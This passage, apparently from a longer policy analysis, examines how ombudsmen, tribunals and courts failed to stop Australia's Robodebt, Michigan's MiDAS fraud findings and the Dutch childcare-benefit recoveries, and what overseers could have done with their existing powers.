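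In one of the blacklist violations, the tax administration waited more than a year before asking its own data protection officer to advise on an assessment of the list's risks. Asking sooner could have worked as an earlier check, because such an officer works inside the organisation and can see a database while people are still using it. An outside authority usually has to hear about a secret list from a journalist or an employee before it can investigate.

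Even with prompt enforcement in 2014, officials would still have applied the all-or-nothing rule to whichever families they selected instead.

### Data-matching rules in Michigan

Michigan had no privacy regulator to ask how MiDAS used personal data, but it was subject to data-matching rules stricter than Australia's voluntary guidelines. A 1988 federal law forbids agencies from cutting or stopping a benefit based on certain computer matches until they have independently verified the information, told the person about it and given them time to contest it. The law covers matches with federal databases, such as the national directory of newly hired workers, but it did not clearly cover comparisons with the quarterly wage reports that Michigan employers sent to the state.

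The US Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 1-16* (October 2015) closed that gap. It required state staff to verify the result of any match, whatever database it came from. Staff also had to make every finding of fraud themselves, because it involves judging a person's credibility and intent. The department presented these requirements as existing federal law, so by its reading Michigan had been breaking the law since MiDAS went live.

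The same letter helps to explain why nobody in Washington had objected earlier. It opens with the "unacceptably high improper payment rate" and describes how hard the department had been working with states to lower it, partly by matching more data. The department was promoting the technique it also had to oversee. Its main sanction, withholding the money that paid for running Michigan's unemployment system, would have hurt the people the department was trying to protect.

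## Ombudsman investigations

In 2017 the ombudsmen of Australia and the Netherlands each investigated their country's scheme while it was still running. They already knew from complaints what was happening to individual people, which auditors and privacy regulators mostly did not know. The Australian ombudsman described false debts in detail but left out his staff's doubts about whether the debts were lawful, and ministers used his report to defend the scheme for the next two years. The Dutch ombudsman concluded that the tax administration had wronged the CAF 11 parents and should compensate them, but the parents waited more than two years for the money.

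### How the Australian investigation began

Richard Glenn was acting Commonwealth Ombudsman from January to April 2017. Glenn (2017), in *Centrelink’s automated debt raising and recovery system*, counted 241 complaints about debts from the online system between November 2016 and January 2017. His office received 1,563 approaches in January 2017 about Centrelink, the DHS programme that pays benefits, up from 835 in July 2016.

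DHS's own figures looked much better, with complaints recorded from fewer than 1 per cent of letter recipients. But Glenn found that DHS often did not count a dispute as a complaint. It also does not appear to have recorded a complaint when one woman, Ms C, emailed the minister for social services to say that she had lost a job because of the stress of her debt and was having suicidal thoughts.

At a briefing on 6 January, before the formal investigation began, the office's staff told DHS to put the compliance team's telephone number on the letters. DHS did so two weeks later. The office opened its own-motion investigation on 10 January, and the scope included whether the scheme complied with legislation.

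Glenn's office asked DHS for documents and legal advice under section 8 of the Ombudsman Act, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Ombudsman gives evidence at Robodebt Royal Commission* (2023). Section 8 covers voluntary inquiries, but under section 9 the office could have served notices requiring officials to produce documents or answer questions. Refusing is an offence, and legal privilege is not an excuse under the Act. Ombudsmen usually prefer to ask, because it is quicker and they have to deal with the same agencies again, but asking only works if the agency is willing to answer honestly.

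### What the departments held back

On 16 January Glenn's staff met DHS and DSS officials. The DSS officials included Serena Wilson, Emma Kate McGuirk and Catherine Halbert. Halbert had stood in for Wilson as deputy secretary in January 2015 and had collated DSS's objections to the proposal. All three knew that the scheme used averaging and that DSS's lawyers had advised against it in 2014. None mentioned the advice, according to the Attorney-General's Department's summary of the Royal Commission's findings.

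On 19 February Louise MacLeod, the acting senior assistant Ombudsman, asked DSS in writing for the legal basis of averaging. Anne Pulford, the lawyer who had worked on both of DSS's legal opinions, told a colleague that the request covered the 2014 advice. A draft reply of 23 February had both opinions attached, but DSS sent only the favourable one from 2017. The Royal Commission concluded that Wilson made that decision. She testified that she could not remember who had made it, and that it might have been her or Halbert.

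The office soon discovered the omission because DHS had separately given it the minute that Scott Morrison signed in February 2015, which recorded DSS's view that the measure needed legislation. On 24 February MacLeod asked DSS about this. On 1 March DSS supplied the text of both opinions and claimed that legislation was no longer necessary, because DHS had taken DSS's concerns into account and changed the process to let recipients correct the tax office's figures.

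There had been no such adjustment. DHS had always intended to let recipients correct the figures. The explanation also did not match what Mark Withnell told DSS officials in 2015, which was that the scheme would not use averaging at all. An honest reply would have been that DHS had promised not to use averaging and was now using it on a large scale.

DSS also made the 2014 advice harder to check. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Inquiry into Oversight Legislation Amendment Bill 2024*, DSS created a new document that combined text from the two opinions instead of sending the original. It left out the instructions given to the lawyers in 2014, from which MacLeod's team could have seen that the lawyers had been asked about essentially the scheme that DHS was now running.

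DHS withheld material too. In January its lawyers had produced a draft advice and a short note by Glyn Fiveash on averaging. The Royal Commission found that Annette Musolino, the chief counsel, knew the office's request covered both documents and took no steps to ensure DHS provided them. Glenn's report thanked DHS for its "cooperation and assistance". Six years later, at a Royal Commission hearing, MacLeod saw emails about the scheme's possible illegality that DHS had never given her office. The New Daily (2023) reported her testimony that the emails showed the department had not been "participating in good faith".

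Even so, the office had enough evidence by March 2017 to know that the legal question was open. It held a minute to a minister stating that the measure needed legislation, an opinion that averaging might be inconsistent with the Act, and a later opinion that reached the opposite conclusion without citing any statutory provision or case. The false explanation only made this conflict look resolved.

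### The passage on legality

On 10 March MacLeod sent Finn Pratt, the secretary of DSS, a draft of the report and invited comments by 27 March. Sharing a draft was proper, since the Ombudsman Act requires an ombudsman to hear an agency before publishing criticism of it. But DHS went well beyond correcting errors. Jason McNamara, a senior official there, readily admitted to the Royal Commission that he had tried to influence the Ombudsman. According to InDaily's *Robodebt officials ‘co-wrote’ Ombudsman’s report* (2022), senior DHS officials "effectively co-wrote" the report.

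Parts of the published text resemble DHS's public defence of the scheme. The summary states that the data matching process was unchanged. That was true, but the relevant change was in what DHS did with the matches, which the summary mentions elsewhere. Glenn also blamed DHS's poor consultation for inaccurate public statements by journalists and welfare organisations. Yet the Australian Council of Social Service, the main body representing welfare organisations, had correctly told the minister in a December letter that averaging was producing wrong debts.

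An earlier draft had also raised the question of whether averaging was lawful, but the final report left this out. Glenn told the Royal Commission that his staff were concerned but "couldn't land a crisp, contrary view", and that he could not decide either way, according to The New Daily (2023). He still doubted the advice he had received, and he accepted that he should have referred the matter to a tribunal, according to InDaily's *Dept kept documents about robodebt legality from Ombudsman inquiry* (2023).

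Glenn had some good reasons for caution. He was filling the post for a few months, an ombudsman cannot give a binding ruling on the law, and Pratt, whose department was responsible for the Act, had assured him in writing that the scheme complied with it. Wrongly declaring a large government programme illegal would have damaged his office. But he could have published the legal doubt without claiming to have settled it. The Royal Commission made the same point, finding that Glenn had taken none of the available steps to resolve the legal question, but "that should not have prevented him from including the draft legality text" (quoted in The Canberra Times).

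### "Accurate, based on the information which is available"

In the report's central finding on accuracy, Glenn said he was satisfied that the online system's debts were "accurate, based on the information which is available to DHS" when it makes the decision.

The qualification greatly weakens the finding. If someone did not reply, DHS used the annual total from the tax office and the dates the employer had given. Any debt the system calculated from those figures without an arithmetical error was accurate in this sense, even if the person owed nothing. DHS also had the power to get better information from employers but had decided not to use that power.

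Glenn's own case studies show how much difference this made. The table lists six complainants whose debts DHS recalculated after they disputed them.

| Complainant | First debt | After review | How DHS came to average the income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms H | A$5,874.53 | Nil | She did not answer the first letter, and the tax data showed a full year in a job she had left in November |
| Ms C | A$4,386.09 | A$507.55 | She agreed with the totals online and did not know how to correct the fortnightly figures |
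| Mr S | A$3,777.43 | Nil | He confirmed the annual figure online because it was correct |
| Ms G | A$2,914.20 | A$610.07 | The letters went to an online account that she used only for health insurance |
| Ms D | A$2,203.24 | A$332.21 | She had payslips but could not work out how to enter them |
| Ms B | A$1,441.64 | A$267.51 | The letters went to her parents' address while she was overseas |

DHS first demanded A$20,597 from these six people, then reduced the total to A$1,717, a fall of 92 per cent. People who complain to an ombudsman are not a random sample, so the percentage cannot be applied to everyone else. But all six original debts passed Glenn's test of accuracy. Even the qualified finding was too generous in Ms H's case because, by her account, she had told Centrelink when she claimed benefit that she had left the job, so the information was already available to DHS.

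Glenn also rejected the widely reported claim that the system had a 20 per cent error rate. About 20 per cent of mismatches had ended without a debt after DHS contacted the person, and he found it reassuring that the rate under the old manual process had been similar, between 17 and 26 per cent. He was right that asking someone to explain a mismatch is not an error, but the figure does not show whether the other 80 per cent of cases ended in the right debt.

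The similarity should have worried Glenn, because staff had previously investigated only the 20,000 riskiest of about 300,000 mismatches a year, whereas the new system was working through the rest. Lower-risk cases ought to end without a debt more often. If they did not, one possible reason was that averaging was turning harmless mismatches into debts. The report notes in a footnote that the later cases might include more that would end without a debt, but Glenn did not apply this point to the 20 per cent.

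Glenn's staff asked DHS whether it had modelled how many debts were likely to be too high. DHS replied in February that it had not. It did not mention its 2014 comparison of averaged and manually calculated debts, which had almost never matched. Glenn concluded that DHS could not say how many debts were wrong or by how much, and suggested that it test a sizeable sample, including people who had never replied. That test would probably have exposed the scheme. But he put the suggestion in the body of the report, and in the formal recommendation he asked only for an evaluation of the system and "further consideration" of how to reduce the risk of recovering too much.

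### Did the Ombudsman find the scheme lawful?

The two later inquiries differ on what Glenn decided about the law. According to the Royal Commission's overview, reproduced by barnoldlaw, he chose not to raise the question of whether averaging had legislative authority. The National Anti-Corruption Commission, citing page 41 of his report, says he determined that the system was operating consistently with legislative and policy requirements.

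The Royal Commission is right. The sentence on page 41 is about whether the system could handle different kinds of income, such as leave payments, termination payments and allowances, and apply the various credits in the income test. Glenn thought the rules for these "accurately capture the legislative and policy requirements". In the next paragraph, he warns that the calculation relies on the customer entering the income for each fortnight correctly.

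In a section on averaging on the following page, he explained that entitlement depends on what a person earned in each fortnight and that tax office data normally lack the detail needed to assess it. He quoted DHS's internal guideline, which allowed averaging only after staff had tried every possible way to find the actual income, and which warned that a debt needs evidence to support it. He then described when the new system used averaging but gave no opinion on whether that was lawful.

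Elsewhere he left a legal question about the 10 per cent penalty open, writing that only the courts could decide whether DHS's procedures gave officials enough discretion. A similar sentence about averaging would have made it much harder to cite the report as a legal endorsement.

The NACC's misreading is understandable, since the Royal Commission's overview also quotes the phrase about legislative requirements without explaining that it concerned types of income. Pratt's letter, which Glenn printed in an appendix, gave the explicit assurance that the whole scheme complied with the law. A hurried reader could easily mistake the department's assurance for the Ombudsman's conclusion.

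### How ministers used the report

Glenn published the report on 10 April 2017. Ministers and officials then cited it as proof that the scheme was lawful and appropriate whenever journalists, opposition politicians, welfare organisations, academics or the Senate committee criticised the scheme. The Royal Commission found that Alan Tudge, the minister for human services, used the report's wording to deflect criticism although he knew the report did not answer the main objections. His successor, Michael Keenan, received the executive summary in January 2018 and testified that he had relied on the report. The Royal Commission thought a close reading would have shown him that the report did not support the claims his department's briefing attributed to it.

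Stopping would have been relatively easy when the report appeared. DHS had suspended averaging from February to August 2017 for people who had received a first letter but had not started or finished the online review, and it could have made that suspension permanent. By the end of January 2017, the online system had produced averaged debts for 99,404 people, and the earlier manual programme had covered 100,000 mismatches. Even if each manual review had produced an averaged debt for a different person, more than half of the 433,000 people later identified in the Federal Court case would have received their debts after January 2017.

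The Canberra Times reports that the Royal Commission judged that the investigation "did more harm than good" because it gave the scheme's supporters "a shield against criticism". The investigation did do some good. DHS began sending first letters by registered post, gave people 28 days from receipt to respond, accepted bank statements as evidence of pay, and paused recovery while it reviewed a debt internally. It also stopped automatically charging the penalty to people who replied and gave personal reasons for misreporting their income. These changes must have spared some people a false debt, but they also made an unlawful scheme easier to defend. People who still did not reply, or could not find old records, could still have their income averaged.

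A franker report might not have ended the scheme in 2017. The government could have rejected it, as it rejected the Senate committee's call two months later to suspend the scheme. But if the Ombudsman had publicly doubted the scheme's legality, DHS would have found it hard to respond without getting an outside legal opinion, and every outside lawyer the departments consulted in the next two years advised against averaging.

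### The follow-up of 2018 and 2019

In October 2018 the Ombudsman's office, by then under Michael Manthorpe, began checking whether DHS had carried out the 2017 recommendations and whether they had worked. It asked, for example, for a detailed update on the 10 per cent penalty. The 2017 recommendations had not dealt with the legality of averaging, so a review confined to them could easily miss that issue.

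Staff at the Ombudsman's office raised the legality of income averaging with the Department of Human Services (DHS). DHS gave its usual answer, that averaging was a last resort based on the best available evidence. According to the Royal Commission's overview on barnoldlaw, DHS then persuaded the Ombudsman not to mention legality in the follow-up report. The report came out in April 2019, a few weeks after DHS received draft advice from the Australian Government Solicitor that it was likely to lose a court case over averaging.

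The office twice identified the central problem but left it out of both published reports. The second omission is harder to excuse because two years had passed, critics had publicly set out the legal argument, and the office had seen how ministers used the first omission.

### The findings on Serena Wilson and Catherine Halbert

The Royal Commission found that both Wilson and Halbert had knowingly engaged in conduct that was intended to mislead the Ombudsman or had that effect, and referred them to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC). In March 2026 the NACC concluded that Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman and that this was serious corrupt conduct, but that Halbert had not engaged in corrupt conduct.

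The Royal Commission based its case against Wilson on several acts. She kept quiet about the 2014 advice at the meeting on 16 January. She knew that the explanation of 1 March falsely claimed that DHS had revised its use of averaging, that DSS had therefore dropped its demand for legislation, and that the 2014 lawyers had been considering a different proposal. She was also involved in the decision to withhold the lawyers' instructions, which would have disproved the last claim.

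Halbert was at the same meeting, and the Royal Commission considered that she, Wilson and a third official, Russell de Burgh, had all acted to mislead the Ombudsman through the false explanation. But it attributed to Wilson alone the 23 February decision to withhold the 2014 advice. The NACC's finding clears Halbert of corruption, but it does not show that DSS's explanation was true or that the Ombudsman had received a full answer.

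Wilson will not face prosecution on the basis of the NACC's investigation. Nine years after the events, the formal consequence of misleading the Ombudsman was a published finding. The NACC made its findings on the balance of probabilities and concluded that the admissible evidence could not prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. Important admissions it obtained cannot be used in a criminal trial.

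### The Dutch National Ombudsman's report on CAF 11

The Dutch National Ombudsman, Reinier van Zutphen, published *Geen powerplay maar fair play* ("Fair play, not power play") on 9 August 2017, four months after Glenn's report. His report concerned the 232 families in CAF 11, whose childcare benefit the tax administration had stopped in 2014. Parents and their lawyer had complained to him after years of trying to get the decisions reversed.

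Van Zutphen found that the tax administration had been disproportionately harsh on the families. It had stopped their benefit before establishing whether each family was entitled to it, then demanded evidence without making clear what was missing. It had also taken far too long to decide on their objections. He recommended that the administration compensate the families.

Van Zutphen had an advantage over Glenn in the standard he applied. A Dutch ombudsman judges whether an authority behaved properly (*behoorlijk*), including whether it treated people fairly and acted proportionately. Van Zutphen could therefore condemn the treatment of the CAF 11 parents without first winning an argument about the benefits law. Glenn could also have criticised conduct as unreasonable or unjust, and he did call it unfair to expect people to find evidence from many years earlier. But he did not conclude that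 DHS should stop raising debts against people who could not find it.

The Dutch government did not pay the compensation, and in September it told the House that it had no evidence of unnecessary suffering. The ministries of Finance and Social Affairs treated CAF 11 as a single case that had gone wrong and was closed. They did not ask whether the tax administration had stopped other groups' benefits in the same way. The state secretary did not promise an investigation into other CAF cases until March 2019, and the first CAF 11 parents received compensation in December 2019.

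The report's scope made this response easier, because its subtitle specified 232 families and its recommendations were about them. Yet assuming that 80 per cent of a group were in the wrong was a general working method. The Netherlands later recognised tens of thousands of parents as victims, and the 232 families were fewer than one in a hundred of them.

The report also left the all-or-nothing rule in place. Removing it would have been harder, because a Dutch ombudsman must respect the legal reasoning of a court that has ruled on the conduct in question, and the highest court was upholding the rule. Van Zutphen could still have recommended that ministers change the law, as an ombudsman may when a lawful rule produces unfair results.

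His report was nevertheless much more useful than Glenn's to people trying to stop the scheme. It gave MPs an official finding, based on the files, that the tax administration had mistreated innocent families. It prompted the parliamentary questions of that August, and Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten could cite it against later denials. In Australia, critics had to argue against their Ombudsman's report as well as the department.

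### Michigan had no ombudsman for benefit claimants

Michigan had ombudsmen for a few groups, including prisoners and children in state care. None had authority over the unemployment agency, and the state had no general ombudsman who could investigate MiDAS.

Steve Gray's law clinic and Congressman Sander Levin did part of an ombudsman's work, but neither could order the agency to open its files or explain its decision rules. The Auditor General could examine the files but did not handle individual complaints, so was less likely to hear early that people were being accused of fraud over letters they had never seen.

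An ombudsman would have had a relatively simple case to investigate. A few dozen complaints from people who had not answered a questionnaire would have revealed the rule that treated a failure to reply as fraud, and the agency could not have defended that rule as a disputed reading of the statute. The Australian experience suggests that much would still have depended on whether the ombudsman was willing to criticize the rule in public.

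### What the investigators could have done with the powers they had

Parliament strengthened the Commonwealth Ombudsman's powers in 2025 through a bill that Parliament of Australia's *Introduction and key issues* describes as adding a statutory duty on agencies to assist. Glenn could have done a good deal without that duty. He should have stopped relying on voluntary requests on 24 February 2017, when his staff learned from DHS's minute that DSS had left something important out of its reply. His office could have used section 9 notices to require both departments to produce every legal advice on averaging, in its original form and with the instructions. It could also have questioned Wilson and Pulford separately about why the two opinions differed. It could have sent DHS a further notice requesting any comparison between averaged and manually calculated debts, wording that would have covered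 the 2014 analysis whether or not DHS regarded it as "modelling".

If the answers had still left Glenn unsure, the Ombudsman Act gave him two options. He could refer the question to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal or recommend that the agency do so. One of the tribunal's members had ruled averaging unlawful on 8 March, two days before the draft report went to DSS, but the decision was unpublished. He could also report that an action "appears to have been contrary to law", which does not require the certainty he thought he lacked.

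The Commonwealth Ombudsman could have had a sample of debts tested before publishing his report, instead of suggesting that DHS do it later. His investigators were already comparing first debts with recalculated ones for people who had complained. They could have picked 60 people at random from those who had not replied and asked DHS to get their pay records from employers. This would have delayed the report by some weeks, but averaging for people who had not completed a review was suspended until August anyway.

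In the follow-up, one notice to DSS might have been enough to obtain the Clayton Utz draft, which concluded that the averaging was unlawful. By October 2018 DSS had held the draft for two months. A demand for all legal advice received since the first investigation would have covered it, even though it was a draft. The office instead accepted explanations from DHS, which did not have the draft and had an obvious interest in defending its own programme.

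Van Zutphen's best opportunity came after he published his report. He could have opened an investigation on his own initiative into the tax administration's other group cases, starting with a list of every childcare organisation whose parents had lost their benefits together. Dutch law also requires an authority to give an ombudsman its reasons if it does not intend to follow a recommendation. He could have set a deadline for that answer and taken a refusal to the House by the end of 2017, while the MPs who had read his report were still asking about it.

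## Individual appeals: why winning a case did not change the scheme

An appeal tribunal corrects individual decisions. Its rulings can correct a whole scheme only if enough people appeal, others can read the reasons, the agency applies the ruling to everyone in the same position, and the tribunal gets the law right. Australia's tribunal mostly rejected income averaging, but in private, and DHS kept using it. In Michigan, tens of thousands of false accusations never reached a judge. The Dutch court that heard parents' appeals published its rulings and settled the law for the whole country, but it upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019.

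### Terry Carney and the unpublished decisions

An Australian who disputed a Robodebt first had to ask DHS for an internal review. She could then go to the first tier of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, where hearings were private and usually only the applicant attended. Either side could take the result to a second tier, where both had to appear and the tribunal usually published its decision. Kyrou (2024), who was then the tribunal's president, says in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* that it did not publish first-tier decisions for privacy and historical reasons.

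These rules let the government control what became public. A recipient who won at the first tier had no reason to appeal, so the case went further only if the government appealed. It never challenged a first-tier decision that ruled against averaging.

Terry Carney, a law professor who had served almost 40 years as a tribunal member, decided his first Robodebt case in March 2017. He ordered the department to answer specific questions of law and invited it to the hearing. The department did not attend, and its written submissions did not answer two of his questions or address whether averaging was lawful. Carney ruled that averaged tax data could not prove an overpayment or create a debt in law.

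The department's lawyers found no grounds to challenge the ruling and no error of law in other first-tier decisions that had rejected averaging. That should have ended the scheme, because if the tribunal made no legal error in ruling that averaging cannot prove a debt, the department had no basis for raising debts that way. DHS instead treated each ruling as settling only one person's debt. It justified continuing by pointing out that not every tribunal member rejected averaging.

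According to Kyrou, a May 2018 recommendation advised against appealing because an appeal would put averaging "squarely into the public arena" and might undermine the whole approach.

The Royal Commission counted 431 first-tier decisions between 2016 and 2022 in which the tribunal was not satisfied that a debt was accurate, because DHS had used averaging. In some the tribunal held that the debts were unlawful, and in others it found only that the calculation was unreliable. It accepted averaging in the circumstances of the case in about 114 other decisions, so DHS lost roughly four out of five. Those 114 decisions gave DHS little support because, as The Canberra Times reported, the Commission found that they, unlike Carney's, did not consider the statutory provisions and legal principles that determined whether averaging was lawful.

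Together that makes about 545 decisions, or one for every 800 of the 433,000 people later identified in the Federal Court case. The true appeal rate was higher, since some appeals were about other points, but most people never reached the tribunal. According to Schneider's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, many could not respond to DHS's letters because of disadvantage, disability or distress. Those who still had their payslips could get DHS to recalculate the debt before a tribunal member looked at the method.

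Even a published tribunal decision does not bind other members, because the tribunal remakes the official's decision rather than ruling on what the law is, as a court does. But a published decision can persuade, and every later applicant could have used Carney's reasoning if his ruling had been published. Only the applicant and the government received it. The department was a party to every case and could compare all the decisions, while each applicant saw only her own. Under its duty as a "model litigant" to deal fairly with opponents, the department should have told the tribunal about Carney's ruling in later cases, but it did not.

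The rulings did not circulate widely inside the government either. Elizabeth Bundy, who ran internal reviews at DHS, admitted to the Royal Commission that she had never read the key 2017 ruling, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). Nor did anyone tell the departmental secretary who had a legal duty to take account of relevant tribunal decisions.

Carney rejected Robodebts four more times in 2017. In September he learned by email that his appointment would not be renewed. Commissioner Holmes found too little evidence to infer that this was an attempt to prevent scrutiny. Carney later said he was pleased, because he could criticise the scheme in public months earlier than if he had stayed. In 2018 he published a journal article on the scheme, which had more effect than his five rulings. Together with another tribunal decision, it prompted DSS to commission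 the Clayton Utz advice, but DSS left the advice in draft.

According to the Attorney-General's Department, the Royal Commission listed the tribunal among the checks that had failed to hinder the scheme. That is harsh on the members who got the law right, but the tribunal as an institution had made hundreds of decisions on the same point and had no duty to report the pattern to ministers. The Administrative Review Council, an official body that monitored administrative law, might have reported the pattern. It lost its funding in the 2015–16 budget, which also introduced Robodebt. Kyrou thinks the Council would probably have called publicly for the scheme to end. That is plausible because the tribunal's president and the Ombudsman were both members, though someone would still have had to bring it the decisions.

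### Michigan's missed deadlines and dismissed cases

Many people whom MiDAS accused of fraud did not know there was a finding to appeal. They had 30 days to contest it, but the agency contacted them through online accounts, which people who had stopped claiming had no reason to check. MiDAS also reviewed cases from as far back as 2007, according to Government Technology, so an accusation could concern a six-year-old claim. Some people found out only when the state took their tax refund or part of their wages, after the deadline had passed. The state auditor found that in 2014 the agency had not given accused people proper notice, so they could not appeal in time, according to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017).

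Nobody had appealed any of the roughly 44,100 fraud findings that the agency reversed in its own review, so no judge had seen them.

Old cases were also hard to contest. In May 2014 the contractor CSG reported, as a problem for the agency's staff, that "source documentation is often no longer available" for cases carried over from the previous computer system. Legally, the missing documents should have counted against the agency, which had to prove fraud. But the software could make a finding without them, and a claimant might need a payslip from 2008 to refute it.

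People who did appeal in time joined a backlog of cases waiting for a judge, which peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015, FOX 17 reported. Fraud hearings were supposed to take place in person, so claimants took time off work and their lawyers and advocates travelled to attend. Deb Fragel, who helps people deal with the agency, described arriving at hearings only to see the case dismissed.

Each dismissal helped the claimant but did not change the software's rules. Judges upheld only 8 per cent of the fraud findings that people appealed, and most of the other cases ended in dismissal. If the agency dropped an accusation at the last minute, or turned up with no evidence, the judge did not have to decide whether an unanswered questionnaire could ever prove intent. The agency could therefore lose almost every contested case without a ruling that it had to apply to everyone else.

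### How the Dutch court came to accept the all-or-nothing rule

A Dutch parent first lodged an objection with the tax administration, then appealed to a district court and finally to the Administrative Jurisdiction Division of the Council of State (Raad van State). *Lessen uit de kinderopvangtoeslagzaken* (2021), the Division's review of its own record, found that the objection stage should have caught many mistakes, but that the tax administration made little use of it for that purpose and rarely held a hearing. From 2008 to 2020 the Division received 1,875 appeals about childcare benefit and ruled on 1,591 of them. About 1,000 of those rulings concerned benefits that the tax administration had set at zero.

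In the first of these zero cases, in 2011 and 2012, parents could prove few or no payments for childcare. One family could account for only €1,600 of the €60,000 it had received. Some parents had given their government login to a dishonest agency, which claimed benefits in their name. In cases like these, the judges accepted the tax administration's strict reading of the Childcare Act and the general act on means-tested benefits.

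Neither act specified what should happen if parents could prove only part of a year's childcare costs. The Division ruled that these parents were entitled to nothing, however small the unproven amount.

This interpretation also removed the usual safeguard. Article 3:4 of the General Administrative Law Act prohibits decisions whose harm is out of proportion to their purpose. But it applies only where the law gives officials a choice, and the Division had read the benefit laws as giving them none.

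The judges had several reasons for being strict. Parliament had deliberately left out a hardship clause, and it wanted parents to pay part of the cost themselves. The tax administration argued in court that if it reclaimed only the unpaid contribution, parents would have nothing to lose by not paying it. This argument has some force for parents who evade payment on purpose, although the tax administration could fine them anyway. It doesn't justify being strict with someone who has lost a receipt.

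By 2015 the typical shortfall was much smaller, often just part of the parents' own contribution. In one case a parent could not account for €190 and had to repay thousands of euros. Parents could also face demands for several years, because the tax administration checked several past years at once. In 2016 the Division was still ruling on benefits for years before 2010.

### Dissent, half measures and settlements

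Judges at the Rotterdam district court read the same laws and applied a proportional rule. They also wrote to the Division, which discussed their letter with district judges at an informal meeting in February 2014. The Division never replied to the letter or addressed their arguments in its judgments. Most other district judges followed the Division, including some who thought the outcome was out of proportion.

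The Division debated the rule intensively in 2014 and again in 2016. Some of its members and lawyers later said that colleagues put so much weight on consistent case law that it was hard to raise concerns about the results. More than sixty judges took part in childcare benefit cases over the years, so no single panel was responsible for keeping the rule in place.

The Division eased the all-or-nothing rule only slightly. In June 2016 it limited recovery to five years, although the statute set no limit, and stopped the tax administration from reclaiming a year's benefit over rounding differences. On 8 March 2017 it ruled for a CAF 11 parent because the tax administration had stopped her payments carelessly and in breach of the rules on suspension. The ruling helped the other CAF 11 families but left the all-or-nothing rule in place.

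From 2015 the Division also steered about a hundred cases to a settlement, roughly a tenth of the cases about benefits set at zero. The parents got a better decision or a payment plan. The Raad van State now believes that settling individual cases kept it from changing the rule. Nobody registered the settlements or told the district courts about them, so district judges kept applying the rule while the highest court helped some parents avoid it.

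The judges did not fully know how their rulings affected families. Civil courts, not the Division, handled disputes about forced collection. When the judges asked at hearings how parents would cope, the tax administration's representatives described a payment plan for parents who were not guilty of malice or gross negligence. These parents could pay in 24 monthly instalments adjusted to their means, and the administration would not pursue the rest. In practice, officials refused most personal plans on grounds of malice or gross negligence. The calculation of what parents could afford also left out some of their other debts. The lawyer Eva González Pérez also complained that the tax office had broken the law by withholding documents, according to DutchNews.nl's *Highest Dutch court accused of ‘discrimination’ after childcare benefits scandal* (2021).

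### The rulings of 23 October 2019

On 23 October 2019 the Division abandoned the rule in two judgments. It held that the tax administration had to apply the proportionality principle both when it decided how much benefit parents were entitled to, even if they could prove only part of their costs, and when it decided how much to reclaim. Parliament had not changed the relevant provisions, but the Division no longer read them as leaving no choice.

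One of the judgments concerned parents who had received €15,937 in each of two years. They could not account for €2,174 in the first year and €8,016 in the second. Under the old rule they stood to repay both years in full, €31,874. If they repay only what they cannot account for, the sum is about

€2,174 + €8,016 = €10,190

That is still a large debt, but it is about a third of the original. The change helped most where the shortfall was small and made no difference to parents who could prove nothing.

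The Division explained that the long run of similar cases had made the financial consequences clearer, and cited reports by the National Ombudsman and a government advisory council. Most of this information had been available for two years. The responsible ministers had decided two weeks earlier to work out a proportional rule, so the court acted after the government it was supposed to check.

### Were the judges only applying the law?

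In December 2020 the committee of the House of Representatives concluded that the administrative courts had helped to perpetuate a ruthless application of the benefits law, "over and above what was prescribed by law". Bart Jan van Ettekoven (2021), the Division's chairman, replied in a law journal the next month that it was decidedly unusual for a parliamentary committee to judge the highest administrative court on a point of law.

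The judges have a reasonable defence in that they applied the law parliament had passed. The House had voted down amendments that would have added a hardship clause. In 2014 it also rejected a motion to investigate the harshness of the recoveries and relax them somewhat. The Dutch constitution forbids judges to review whether an act of parliament is constitutional. Legal scholars have since mostly called the judges' strict reading of the law wrong, but they published no criticism of it before October 2019.

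The defence of the old reading holds for parents who could prove no payments, because a proportional rule would have produced the same demand. It fails for parents who could prove some of their payments, since parliament had never decided what should follow from partial proof. The lack of a hardship clause does not settle the matter, because such a clause lets officials depart from a rule, and the question was whether the acts contained this rule at all. The five-year limit of 2016 shows that the Division was willing to restrain the tax administration where the statute was silent. According to DutchNews.nl, Bert Marseille, a professor at the University of Groningen, argued that the law had not obliged the tax office to make such demands, so the courts had not been obliged to approve them. A minority of scholars still defend the old reading, more often for the provision on recovery than for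 those on entitlement.

The defence also let officials and the court each place responsibility elsewhere. At the end of 2012 officials told the state secretary, Frans Weekers, that the court had left him no alternative to full recovery, while the court was relying on what parliament had left out of the law.

The Council of State's advisory division had advised the government to include a hardship clause. The government refused, and the Council's judges then treated that refusal as a reason to be strict. In November 2021, *Motie van de leden Van Nispen en Omtzigt*, a motion by two MPs, raised the old objection that a body that advises the government should not also judge disputes between the government and citizens, because it may appear biased.

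In a review published that same month, the Division found that it could and should have changed course earlier, and it apologised to the parents. The 2024 parliamentary inquiry was harsher, finding that the court had approved the rule for years despite knowing its "disastrous consequences", according to NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov’t was “blind to the people”*. The judges probably did know little about forced collection, as the review says, but they knew the sums. A demand for thousands of euros over a missing €190 was reason enough to ask whether the law really required it.

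Aleid Wolfsen, chairman of the Dutch Data Protection Authority, accused the court of taking part in discrimination because it had not noticed how many of the parents had dual nationality. That pattern was harder to see because the cases were spread over a decade and dozens of judges. Wolfsen's own authority, which was responsible for looking for it, did not report on the use of nationality until July 2020.

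### What an overseer can read from appeal figures

Agencies hold records of the appeals against them, and an overseer can ask for these without understanding the software. The number of decisions overturned is easy to misread. Suppose that an agency issues 10,000 debts, 400 people appeal and 320 of them win. The agency can truthfully report that tribunals have overturned 3.2 per cent of its decisions, although it lost 80 per cent of the cases that anyone examined. If half of the other 9,600 debts are also wrong, appeals have corrected only a small share of the errors:

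320 ÷ (320 + 4,800) ≈ 6%

An overseer therefore needs both the reversal rate and the share of people who appeal. People who appeal are not a random sample, but a high reversal rate is reason enough to check a random selection of the cases that were not appealed. A low share of appeals can also be a warning. Most people who learn that they owe $12,000 for a fraud they did not commit will object, so if few people appeal, the overseer should find out how many letters came back undelivered and how many online messages were never opened.

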